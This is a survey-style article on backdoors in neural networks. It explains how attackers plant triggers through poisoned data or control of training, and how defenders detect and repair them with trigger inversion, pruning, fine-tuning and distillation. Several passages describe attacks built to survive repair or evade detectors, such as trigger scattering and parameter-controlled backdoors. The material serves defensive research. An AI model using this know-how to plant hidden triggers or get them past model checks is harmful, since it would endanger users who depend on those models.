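# Trade-offs between persistence, stealth and clean accuracy in neural network backdoors

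## What a backdoor is, and how defenders find and remove one

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only when the input carries the attacker's trigger, a particular pattern or property. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, though language models can carry backdoors too. The attacker wants the backdoor to survive attempts to repair the model (persistence), the model to be indistinguishable from a clean one (stealth), and the model to do its ordinary job as well as a clean one would (clean accuracy). Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can achieve all three or must give up some of one to gain another.

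Suppose a company building driver-assistance software downloads a model that classifies road signs. The model scores well on the company's own test photographs, but whoever trained it also trained it to classify any sign with a certain yellow sticker as a speed limit. A car that relies on the model may therefore drive past a stickered stop sign. The company's tests do not reveal the problem because none of its photographs shows the sticker. The sticker is the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants, here the share of stickered signs that it classifies as speed limits.

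Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a model very close to this one. They copied training photographs of American road signs, added a sticker and a false label to each copy, and trained a standard sign detector on the originals and the copies. With each of three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), the model classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. On clean signs, the three models had average accuracies of 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. These averages slightly understate the loss of clean accuracy. With the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful buyer might have noticed.

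In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards agency NIST (2025) counts BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Later researchers replaced the visible patch with faint blended images, reflections, or objects such as sunglasses and earrings.

A network can hold both behaviours because it has spare capacity. It is made of layers of simple units, called neurons, that each respond to some feature of the input. Training sets the weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in their sign detector that became active only when a sticker was present. The rest of the network behaved the same with or without the sticker.

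Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually imperceptibly, to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial change works on the one image it was made for, whereas a single backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images. The distinction is less clear in practice, because honest training can also leave a model with shortcuts, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds, that an attacker can sometimes exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call these "natural" trojans. They complicate detection, because finding a trigger that works does not prove that someone planted it.

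### Two kinds of attacker

A poisoning attacker can alter only some of the training data. In the road-sign example, the attacker uploads stickered photographs with false labels to a public collection, and a developer unknowingly trains on them. A supply-chain attacker controls the training itself, or edits the weights directly, and then hands over the finished model. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews both kinds of attack. It shows that an attacker who controls training has more options, such as penalising the network for any internal difference between triggered and clean images, which makes the backdoor harder to find. Evidence about one attacker therefore does not automatically apply to the other, because someone who can only upload pictures cannot use a stealthy attack that depends on rewriting the training objective.

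BadNets fits partly into both categories. Gu and colleagues assumed a supply-chain attacker, but their basic method needs only poisoned data, and later researchers use it as a standard poisoning attack. One of their experiments did need the supply-chain attacker's extra power. They simulated a user retraining the last layers of a backdoored American sign model on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, and the new model was right on 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of stickered ones. A model retrained from a clean one lost only 2.5 percentage points when stickers were added. In this early case, strengthening the backdoor reduced clean accuracy. When they amplified the weights leading into the neurons that respond to the sticker before handing the model over, accuracy fell further on stickered signs, to 45.1% at one setting, but also fell on clean signs, to 68.3%.

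In 2017, replacing a good model with a malicious one looked fairly easy. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained networks, and found 22 entries without a checksum, a short code that lets users verify a download. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch.

### Detection and repair

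A company that downloads a model usually has the model and some trusted images, but not the original training data. TrojAI, the American intelligence community's research programme on backdoors, concentrated on finished models for this reason, as Reese and colleagues explain in its final report.

Detection means checking whether a model contains a backdoor, although some detectors instead check whether a particular input carries a trigger. Repair means changing the model so that any backdoor stops working. It doesn't require suspecting a backdoor, so a cautious company can repair every model it downloads. Ordinary work, such as adapting a model to another country's signs, can also act as a repair unintentionally. Detection leaves the backdoor in place, so the user still has to discard the model or repair it. Wang and colleagues note that discarding is not always practical, for example when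 the task is unusual and no other supplier exists.

The attacker's three goals follow from these habits. If the company detects the backdoor, it can throw the model away, and the attacker gains nothing. If the backdoor is fragile, routine retraining erases it before any car encounters a sticker. The company also will not adopt an inaccurate model. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts a model only if it reaches a target accuracy on images that the attacker has never seen.

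### Trigger inversion

The best-known way to detect a backdoor in a finished classifier is trigger inversion, a search for a small input change that sends most inputs to one class. Wang and colleagues introduced it with Neural Cleanse. They reasoned that making a clean traffic-sign classifier label every kind of sign "speed limit" takes a large alteration, whereas if a sticker triggers a backdoor to that class, the smallest alteration that works can be no larger than the sticker.

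In the first of the method's three steps, the defender picks a class and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images of all other classes to it. If x is an image, Δ the colours of the patch and m a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how far the patch covers each pixel, the altered image is (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise the model's error in assigning altered images to the chosen class plus λ times the total of the mask's values. The second term keeps the patch small, and λ sets its weight. Wang and colleagues tuned λ so that the patch moved more than 99% of clean images into the chosen class. In the second step, the defender repeats the search for every class, which gives 43 patches for a road-sign model with 43 classes.

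In the third step, the defender checks whether any patch is abnormally small. Patch sizes vary even in a clean model, so the defender needs a measure of normal variation that one odd value cannot distort. Neural Cleanse finds the median patch size, then each patch's distance from that median, then the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation. A class's anomaly index is its patch's distance from the median size divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The constant makes the index roughly equivalent to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class as backdoored if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels and the median distance is 15. A class that needs only 20 pixels has an index of 80 ÷ (1.4826 × 15), or about 3.6, so the method flags it.

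This worked well in the original tests, where all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. On German road signs, the recovered patch appeared in the same corner as the attacker's white square and covered 14.7 pixels, compared with 16 for the real trigger. The method also raised false alarms, including on 23 clean classes in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes.

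Wang and colleagues also looked for ways to defeat their own method, and found several:

- Once the trigger on the German signs grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, its patch no longer stood out from those of clean classes.
- With separate backdoors in more than 8 of the 43 classes, small patches became too common to count as outliers.
- A trigger that works only on signs of one class escapes a search across all classes, and the defender has to examine pairs of classes instead.

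*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, observes that a search for small fixed patterns fails when the trigger is a change of style across the whole image. A search can also find a "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), which uses a common set of small photographs, the trigger recovered for the class "airplane" looks like an actual airplane, so it succeeds without any poisoning.

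Even so, Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. It takes far more computing than looking for statistical oddities in the weights. They do not extend their judgment to large language models, which have too many possible inputs for such a search to be feasible. Other detectors look for outliers among a model's internal features or its individual neurons.

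### Ways to repair a model

Defenders can try to remove a backdoor by pruning, which means deleting neurons. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran trusted inputs through a network and deleted the neurons that responded least. The first deletions changed nothing. The next ones removed neurons that only the trigger activates, so the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held. Further deletions reduced clean accuracy. Because the defender doesn't know the trigger, she cannot measure the attack success rate and has to stop when clean accuracy has fallen as far as she will accept. With that limit set at about 4%, pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in face recognition, from 77% to 13% in speech recognition and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. The same researchers then designed an attack that confines the backdoor to neurons that clean inputs also use.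 Pruning disabled this backdoor in the face model only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the model on a small set of trusted data. Liu and colleagues explain that a backdoor may survive this because training changes only the weights of neurons that some training input activates, and clean inputs do not activate the backdoor neurons. On traffic signs, fine-tuning alone lowered the attack success rate only from 99% to 92%. Pruning before fine-tuning lowered it to 29%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. In face recognition, however, fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. Wang and colleagues found that a short round of fine-tuning on clean images left four BadNets models with attack success rates above 93%. The rates fell below 7% when they pasted the trigger that Neural Cleanse had recovered during detection onto some of those images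 and kept the correct labels.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, fine-tuned a copy of the backdoored model, used the copy as teacher, and trained the original to match the teacher's pattern of internal activity. They compared this with other repairs on six attacks, giving each defender 5% of the clean training data:

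| Repair | Average attack success rate | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 7.2% | 80.8% |

Fine-pruning did worse than plain fine-tuning here, though its inventors had found the opposite on traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect that the last layer of their network had too few neurons, so the backdoor and ordinary functions shared them. One can't conclude much from a backdoor surviving fine-tuning without also knowing the network, the data and how much accuracy the defender gave up.

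Distilling into a new model goes further, because the student doesn't have to reuse the teacher's weights. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, replaced part of the student's weights with random values and trained it on the teacher's answers to clean, unlabelled images. None of these images contains the trigger, so the teacher's answers give the student no examples of the backdoor behaviour to learn from. For BadNets, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.0%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, trained entirely new students on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the success rate of BadNets fell from 99.1% to 0.1%. Three other well-known attacks also ended below 1%. The students were about as accurate as a student trained from a clean teacher.

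The same work describes an exception. Lee and colleagues built backdoors whose trigger is a pattern that already occurs in ordinary photographs, so the teacher displays the behaviour on clean images and the student learns it. Attack success rates in the students stayed between 94.8% and 99.0%. The attack required a supply-chain attacker and reduced the teacher's clean accuracy. The larger of their two teachers had a clean accuracy of 73.1% or 74.6%, depending on the kind of pattern, against 76.7% without a backdoor. The effect disappeared when the distillation images included none from the attacker's target class.

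Fine-tuning and distillation both depend on the images the defender trains with. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) showed that poisoned distillation images can give a student a strong backdoor even when its teacher is clean. A company that repairs a model with images from the open web may therefore let an attacker plant another backdoor.

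## How persistence, stealth and clean accuracy are defined and measured

### Persistence

A company can remove any backdoor by resetting every weight in the model to a random value, but it then has no working model. Whether a backdoor survives repair therefore depends on how much clean accuracy the company is willing to lose. Persistence is really a curve, which plots the attack success rate that remains against the accuracy that the repair has cost. Nils Lukas and Florian Kerschbaum define it this way in *Pick your Poison*, under the name "robustness", and set out a procedure for measuring it that they call the robustness game:

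1. The defender collects n clean images and m images that a poisoning attacker has altered. She may filter the collection.
2. She trains a model on the images that are left.
3. She repairs the model with r trusted images. She may also add safeguards when she puts it to use.
4. The experimenter measures clean accuracy on fresh clean images and the attack success rate on fresh triggered ones.

In the last step, the experimenter subtracts the share of triggered images that already belong to the attacker's target class. Without this correction, a clean model would appear to have an attack success rate of about 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes.

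One way to score a defence is to subtract the attack success rate from the clean accuracy. This gives a model with 93% accuracy and 5% attack success the same score as one with 90% and 2%, though some users would prefer one to the other. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore keep the whole trade-off curve between the two measures and let the defender choose a point on it.

Comparing attacks by a single number requires an accuracy budget. Let θ₀ be the model before repair and θ any version of it that the defender reaches during repair. Persistence at budget Δ is then

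P(Δ) = the lowest attack success rate of any θ for which accuracy(θ₀) − accuracy(θ) ≤ Δ.

Lukas and Kerschbaum set Δ at 2 percentage points, so they stop repairing a model that started at 95% accuracy once it falls below 93%. They call the model repaired if P(Δ) is 5% or less. They knew of no other paper on defences that stated such a limit, although the fine-pruning paper had in effect used one of about 4 points. The choice of limit can decide whether a model counts as repaired. Suppose that repairing a road-sign model lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 60% after one point of accuracy is lost, and to 4% after two. The model then counts as repaired if the limit is 2 points, but not if it is 1 point.

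A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which settings of a repair method best remove the backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore have the defender plant a BadNets backdoor using trusted images, then choose the settings that remove it most thoroughly within the budget. This works to the extent that the unknown backdoor resembles BadNets. Any measured value of P(Δ) is also specific to one repair method, and a better method could lower it.

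The 5% threshold is appropriate when an attacker gets only one chance, such as someone who puts a sticker on a particular stop sign. But someone who uploads forbidden pictures to a website with an automatic filter can try again with another picture. If each attempt works independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with p = 2% counts as repaired, yet this probability is 64% after 50 attempts and 87% after 100. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a filter that blocks one picture will probably block a similar one. Some of the remaining 2% may also be ordinary error, which evaluators can check by measuring how often a clean model gives the attacker's label to the same triggered images.

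A low attack success rate also does not prove that the backdoor has gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that traces of it can remain in a repaired model, and an attacker may be able to use them to reactivate it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text. After pruning-based repairs, further training on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. A clean model can also learn a backdoor from poisoned examples, so this result alone proves little. But the rate rose much more slowly after a different repair, which removes certain directions from the weights, and this suggests that pruning had left part of the backdoor in place. P(Δ) does not measure such dormant backdoors, which matter if the company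 goes on training the repaired model with data that the attacker can reach.

Some papers use "robustness" in another sense. In *LADDER*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use it for a trigger that survives image processing, where the defender blurs, brightens or compresses each incoming picture and leaves the model unchanged. Their poisoning attack hides the trigger in the broad, gradual variations of an image, because blurring and compression mostly destroy fine detail. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate averaged 90.2% over eight kinds and strengths of processing. Only the mildest compression, which lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points, would suit a defender willing to lose at most 2 points. The lighter of two standard blurs cut clean accuracy from 92.8% to 66.4%. Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested separately whether the backdoor survives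 repair by fine-pruning, and found that clean accuracy fell faster than attack success.

### Stealth

Ideal stealth means that no test, including tests not yet invented, can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, point out that nobody can observe this directly. They distinguish it from measurable footprints and from evading a particular defence. A paper that calls an attack stealthy may have evidence for only one of these.

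Cryptographers define ideal stealth precisely by considering only tests that a computer can run in a reasonable time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the attacker's models from those that a given training procedure produces. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the algorithm can access. In the white-box version it can read every weight, and in the black-box version it can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. An even more restricted version allows only summary statistics, such as the model's average error.

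*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) defines ideal white-box stealth through a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give the detector a clean model or a backdoored one, and the detector guesses which it received. The detector's advantage is |2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1|, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector's advantage shrinks towards 0 as the network's layers get wider.

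The clean models in this game can be any models that do their job and contain no planted trigger, such as a normal model with a little random noise added to its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this does not weaken the guarantee, since a sound detector should never flag a harmless model. However, a cautious buyer might be willing to reject every model with unusual weights, even harmless ones, and the definition does not guarantee that a backdoored model would get past such a buyer.

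Limited computing time is not the only obstacle to detection. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a detector that faces clean and backdoored models equally often. Even if it has the training data and knows exactly how the attacker makes poisoned examples, its probability of error is at least

½ − ½ · γ · N · d.

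Here N is the number of training examples and γ is the fraction that the attacker replaces. The total variation distance d is the most that any event's probability differs between clean and poisoned examples. If the attacker replaces about 50 examples and d is 0.01, the detector is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The bound doesn't limit detection of BadNets, because a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" hardly ever occurs in clean data, so d is close to 1. Detection is harder without knowledge of the attack, and Pichler and colleagues prove that no single detector works against every attack unless the data can take only a few possible values.

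Researchers can measure stealth by running Lukas and Kerschbaum's detectability game. The experimenter trains one model on n clean and m poisoned images and another on n + m clean images, using the same procedure and starting weights. She tosses a coin to choose one model and gives it to the detector with r trusted images, but without the training data. The detector wins if it correctly classifies the model as backdoored or clean.

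Lukas and Kerschbaum measure detectability by training many models and having a detector give each a suspicion score. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An area near 0.5 means that this detector does no better than chance, though another might still detect the backdoor. For each number of poisoned images, Lukas and Kerschbaum trained 20 models on CIFAR-10 but only three on ImageNet, where training takes far more compute, so their ImageNet figures are less precise.

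A test of a detector needs clean models, because a detector that flags every model will catch every backdoor. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all papers on defences test only backdoored models and report no false-alarm rate. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, recommends reporting what a defence does when there is no attack. Even a detector with a good area under the curve may not help a company that has to pick one threshold. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models contain a backdoor and the threshold gives 5% false alarms, the detector will flag about 50 clean models and at most 10 backdoored ones.

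Researchers usually measure a backdoor's footprint using knowledge that a defender lacks. In the inputs, the footprint is how much the trigger changes a picture. In the features, it is how clearly triggered pictures form a separate cluster inside the network. In the weights, it is how much the backdoor relies on a few channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same feature in different parts of the image. One way to find those channels is to add the trigger to many images and record which channels react most, which requires having the trigger. A defender may therefore miss a backdoor with a large footprint. A backdoor can also have a small footprint in the inputs and a large one in the weights. The input footprint itself can be ambiguous, because some attackers use a fainter trigger in the training images than in the pictures they later want the model to misclassify.

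Evading a specific detector is even weaker evidence of stealth. In tests by Liu, Qiao and colleagues, models with the LADDER backdoor scored below 2, the threshold Neural Cleanse uses to flag a model, on all five sets of images. But Neural Cleanse looks for small fixed patches, and the LADDER trigger spreads thinly over the whole picture, so this result is little evidence that the backdoor would evade other kinds of detector. The attack also evaded STRIP, which overlays other pictures on a suspicious input and flags it if the model's prediction hardly changes. Liu, Qiao and colleagues explain that the overlay destroys their trigger, so the predictions change just as they would for a clean picture.

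A model that never learned the backdoor can do well on all these measures because it is in effect clean, so a figure for stealth means little without the attack success rate before repair. In one example from Tajalli and colleagues, an attack with a 98.4% success rate shifted the network's features by 1.36 on their scale. With fewer poisoned images, the same attack had a 4.7% success rate and a shift of only 0.05. Of their 76 combinations of attack, image set and amount of poison, 15 had success rates below 60%.

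### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but comparisons can easily mislead. Planting a backdoor can lower accuracy, and so can repairing the model later. The attacker wants to keep the first loss small. To measure that loss, a researcher needs a clean model with the same design and training, using the same images without the poison. On CIFAR-10, the clean models of Lukas and Kerschbaum had an accuracy of 95.3%, those of Tajalli and colleagues 94.7%, and those of Liu, Qiao and colleagues 93.1%, although all three groups used close variants of one 18-layer network. The gap of up to 2.2 points between these clean models is larger than the whole accuracy budget. A buyer rarely has a matching clean model, and can only measure how much accuracy repair removes from the model she received.

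Models trained with the same procedure still differ, because training usually starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found that the random seed alone could explain a gap of 0.5 points on CIFAR-10. Picard's 50 runs on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5 points, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

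If the accuracy of single runs has a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.15, or 0.21 points. Tajalli and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.5% for a BadNets model and 94.7% for the clean one, a gap of about that size. Another of their backdoored models reached 95.0%, and the LADDER model for face attributes beat its clean counterpart by 0.37 points. Such small gains are weak evidence that backdoors improve models, and losses of this size should be treated with the same caution. With ten runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.07 points, and a real gap of 0.2 points would stand out. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* therefore recommends several runs, with averages and standard deviations.

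Jordan also showed that most of this variation comes from the particular images in the test set. Models in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than the average model on the other half. A model's errors on different images were almost independent, so a larger test set would also reduce the noise. This does not hold for test images that differ systematically from the training images, where models from different runs do differ in quality.

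A small drop in overall accuracy can hide a large drop in one class. With ten equally common classes, a repair that lowers overall accuracy by 2 points could lower accuracy in a single class by 20 points, and with 43 such classes, by 86. Planting a backdoor can have the same effect, as it did with the bomb sticker in BadNets. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) notes that papers on repair still commonly report only overall accuracy.

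### Trade-offs as Pareto fronts

One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the attacks that no other attack dominates. If attacks with different results share the front, there is a trade-off, because an attacker who switches from one to another gains on one goal and loses on another. Here are four invented attacks:

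| Attack | Persistence at a 2-point budget | Detectability | Clean accuracy lost in planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.90 | 0.2 points |
| B | 10% | 0.60 | 0.2 points |
| C | 50% | 0.92 | 0.5 points |
| D | 65% | 0.58 | 3.0 points |

The attacker wants high persistence, low detectability and a small loss of clean accuracy. Attack A dominates C because it is more persistent, is harder to detect and lowers clean accuracy less. No attack dominates A, B or D, so these three make up the Pareto front. B is much harder to detect than A but far less persistent. D is more persistent and harder to detect than both A and B, but it lowers clean accuracy by 3 points.

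A researcher who ignored clean accuracy would find that D dominates all the others, and might conclude that there is no trade-off. Noise can also change the front. If A and C each come from a single training run, the 0.3-point difference between them could be chance. C would join the front if more runs showed that it lost less accuracy than A.

An attack that does nothing has a persistence of 0%, a detectability of 0.5 and no accuracy loss. A working attack could dominate it only if it were completely undetectable and caused no accuracy loss, so the inactive attack will nearly always be on the Pareto front. Researchers can exclude such attacks by requiring a minimum attack success rate before repair.

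LADDER shows how much a front can depend on the search method used to find it. Liu, Qiao and colleagues wanted triggers that were both faint and reliable. They first minimised a weighted sum of the attack's failures and the trigger's size. As they gave more weight to success, the attack failed less often but the trigger grew larger, which they took as evidence of an inherent conflict. Hardly any of these triggers met both aims. They then used an evolutionary search, which alters and recombines a population of triggers and favours those that no other trigger dominates. Most of the triggers it found met both aims. Some conflict may remain among these better triggers, but much of the trade-off seen at first came from the weaker search method.

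Any experimental front is provisional in this way. A better attack pushes it outwards, and a better detector or repair method pulls it back. Lukas and Kerschbaum draw one front for poisoning attackers and another for attackers who control training, and both fronts describe only the attacks and defences tested. A proven limit would be a theorem that no attack of a given kind can pass a certain line, even with methods not yet invented. Pichler and colleagues' bound on detection error is a theorem of this type, but it limits detectors rather than attackers and does not involve repair or clean accuracy.

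## Whether surviving repair makes a poisoned model easier to detect

An attacker who can only poison training data can make a backdoor harder to repair by adding more poisoned images. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that the extra images also make the trained model easier to recognise as backdoored, so the attacker has to give up stealth to gain persistence. Their experiments are the original evidence for this trade-off. Other research supports parts of their argument but also describes ways an attacker might avoid the trade-off.

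### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Repair weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. A backdoor that survives repair must therefore start with a strong link.
2. A poisoning attacker cannot edit the weights, so the main way to strengthen the link is to add poisoned images.
3. A strong link makes the model unusually ready to choose the attacker's class. Even changes that only loosely resemble the trigger can be enough.
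4. Trigger inversion searches for small changes of this kind, so it detects strong backdoors more easily.

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that poisoning more of the training data makes a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. Suppose an attacker adds stop signs with stickers, labeled as speed limits, to a developer's training data. If the attacker adds only a handful (under-poisoning), the model may learn the sticker weakly, and a company that repairs every model will remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. If the attacker adds thousands (over-poisoning), the backdoor may survive repair, but a defender who looks for small patches that turn signs into speed limits will probably find one and reject the model. There is also a related theoretical argument that a backdoor is detectable if it is the strongest feature in the training data.

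The trade-off would weaken if an attacker could strengthen the link without adding poison, or could have a strong link without the telltale sensitivity.

### The founding experiments

Lukas and Kerschbaum planted backdoors in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They trained the CIFAR-10 models from scratch on poisoned data. Training from scratch would have taken too much computing for ImageNet and CLIP, so they fine-tuned clean models on poisoned data. They measured persistence and detectability with their two games and an accuracy budget of 2 points. They also developed a new repair method and a new detector, because a weak defence would make any attack look effective.

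Their repair method changes how the network represents images. Before choosing a class, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal features. Images of one class have similar features, and triggered images tend to form a dense cluster. The defender copies the suspect model and trains the copy on trusted images, while the original stays fixed. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for those of the copy, the training minimises

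classification error + λ₁ · alignment + λ₂ · ‖θ − θ₀‖.

The last term keeps the weights close to the original ones, which helps to preserve clean accuracy. The alignment term is large when the copy arranges the classes as the original did. Let c_i be the average features of class i in the original and ĉ_i its average features in the copy. The alignment term is the sum, over all pairs of classes i and j, of

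cos(c_i − c_j, ĉ_i − ĉ_j) + cos(ĉ_i, ĉ_j).

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, so the training turns the classes away from their old positions. Clean images move with their classes. The trusted images do not contain the trigger, so the training does not move triggered images with them, and the features of triggered images stop matching those of the attacker's class. The method assumes that a poisoning attacker influences what a model learns but not which weights store it.

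The detector, calibrated trigger inversion, aims to avoid the false triggers that Neural Cleanse often finds. The defender makes a repaired copy of the suspect model. For each class, she then searches for a pattern that makes the suspect model assign images to that class while the repaired copy still classifies them correctly. The search avoids patterns that exploit a general weakness of the network because they should fool both models, while a planted trigger should fool only the suspect. The score of a class is the difference between the pattern's success rates in the two models, and the highest class score is the model's suspicion score. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the method does not rely on the pattern's size.

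Lukas and Kerschbaum varied the number of poisoned images in BadNets, using a small picture of an apple as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 5 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 69% and a detectability of 0.56, close to chance, while 20 gave 99% and 0.80. On ImageNet, 100 poisoned images gave a success rate of 3% and a detectability of 0.57, while 4,000 gave about 93% and 0.96. Calibrated trigger inversion outperformed Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images.

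Repair also reduced clean accuracy more when the model had learned from more poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, using trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, repair lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point after training with 10 poisoned images and by nearly 2 points after training with 2,000. On ImageNet, persistence also rose with the amount of poison. In a version of BadNets that leaves all labels correct and puts the trigger only on images of the attacker's class, repair failed at the highest dose but succeeded at two lower ones.

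They then compared six attacks at fixed doses. Besides BadNets, these were a faint picture blended over the whole image, a patch with random parts missing, a trigger computed to fool a separate model, a reflection, and a slight warping of the image. The table gives the success rates before and after their repair with 1% trusted data:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success before repair | Detectability | Success after repair | ImageNet: success before repair | Detectability | Success after repair |
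|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.76 | 3% | 97% | 0.97 | 20% |
| Blended picture | 94% | 0.65 | 0% | 56% | 0.95 | 44% |
| Partial patch | 100% | 0.73 | 0% | 75% | 1.00 | 48% |
| Computed trigger | 98% | 0.68 | 1% | 46% | 0.55 | 7% |
| Reflection | 38% | 0.70 | 3% | 74% | 1.00 | 3% |
| Warping | 29% | 0.65 | 4% | 20% | 0.63 | 2% |

The ImageNet results fit the argument fairly well. The three attacks that survived repair best were all easy to detect, and the two that were hard to detect barely survived. The reflection attack neither survived repair nor evaded detection. With 2.5% trusted data, the repair brought all six attacks down to 5% or less. The detector caught reflections surprisingly reliably, given that it looks for one fixed pattern and a reflection isn't one. Lukas and Kerschbaum explain that poisoning makes the model more sensitive to changes that lead to the attacker's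 class, so the search finds a pattern that works even when it doesn't resemble the real trigger.

Most backdoors in CLIP survived repair with 1% trusted data and the 2-point limit on accuracy loss. Removing them completely often reduced accuracy by more than that, in some cases by 8 points. The detector still reliably identified the models as backdoored. Lukas and Kerschbaum conclude that backdoors in larger models trained on more data are both more persistent and easier to detect. The training method could also explain the difference, because they fine-tuned a clean CLIP model on poisoned data but trained the small CIFAR-10 models on such data from the start.

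Finally, Lukas and Kerschbaum designed two attacks against their own defences. Trigger scattering is a poisoning attack that splits the trigger into eight pieces and puts one in each poisoned image. The attacker later shows all eight at once, which works after repair because the model keeps a weak link to each piece. After repair with 5% trusted data, at least 35% of triggered images still activated the backdoor, but the attack was easy to detect. The parameter-controlled backdoor requires a supply-chain attacker, who confines the hidden behaviour to a small random subset of the weights. Its success rate was still at least 75% after repair, and its detectability was at most 0.66. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore limit their claim to poisoning attackers, for whom they found no attack that was both persistent and hard to detect.

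### Weaknesses in the evidence

The detectability figures come from few models. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained 20 CIFAR-10 models for each dose, ten of them backdoored, and repeated the experiment three times. If a detector were only guessing, its area under the curve for ten backdoored and ten clean models would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, or about 0.08 when averaged over three independent repetitions. The rise from 0.56 to 0.80 is probably real, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be chance. On ImageNet, they trained only three models for each dose, so each repetition compares at most nine pairs of backdoored and clean models. Each success rate after repair comes from a single run.

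Extra poison also affects detectability and persistence differently. On CIFAR-10, detectability was 0.80 with 20 poisoned images and 0.76 with 50, and Lukas and Kerschbaum note that it hardly increases once the attack success rate is nearly perfect. Repair, however, was still harder with 2,000 images than with 10. If detectability stays level over that range, an attacker who already has a reliable backdoor can make it more persistent without making it easier to detect, at least for a defender who sees only the finished model. A developer who inspects the training data would have more poisoned images to find. The gain in persistence was small on CIFAR-10, where even the most heavily poisoned model could be repaired within the 2-point limit.

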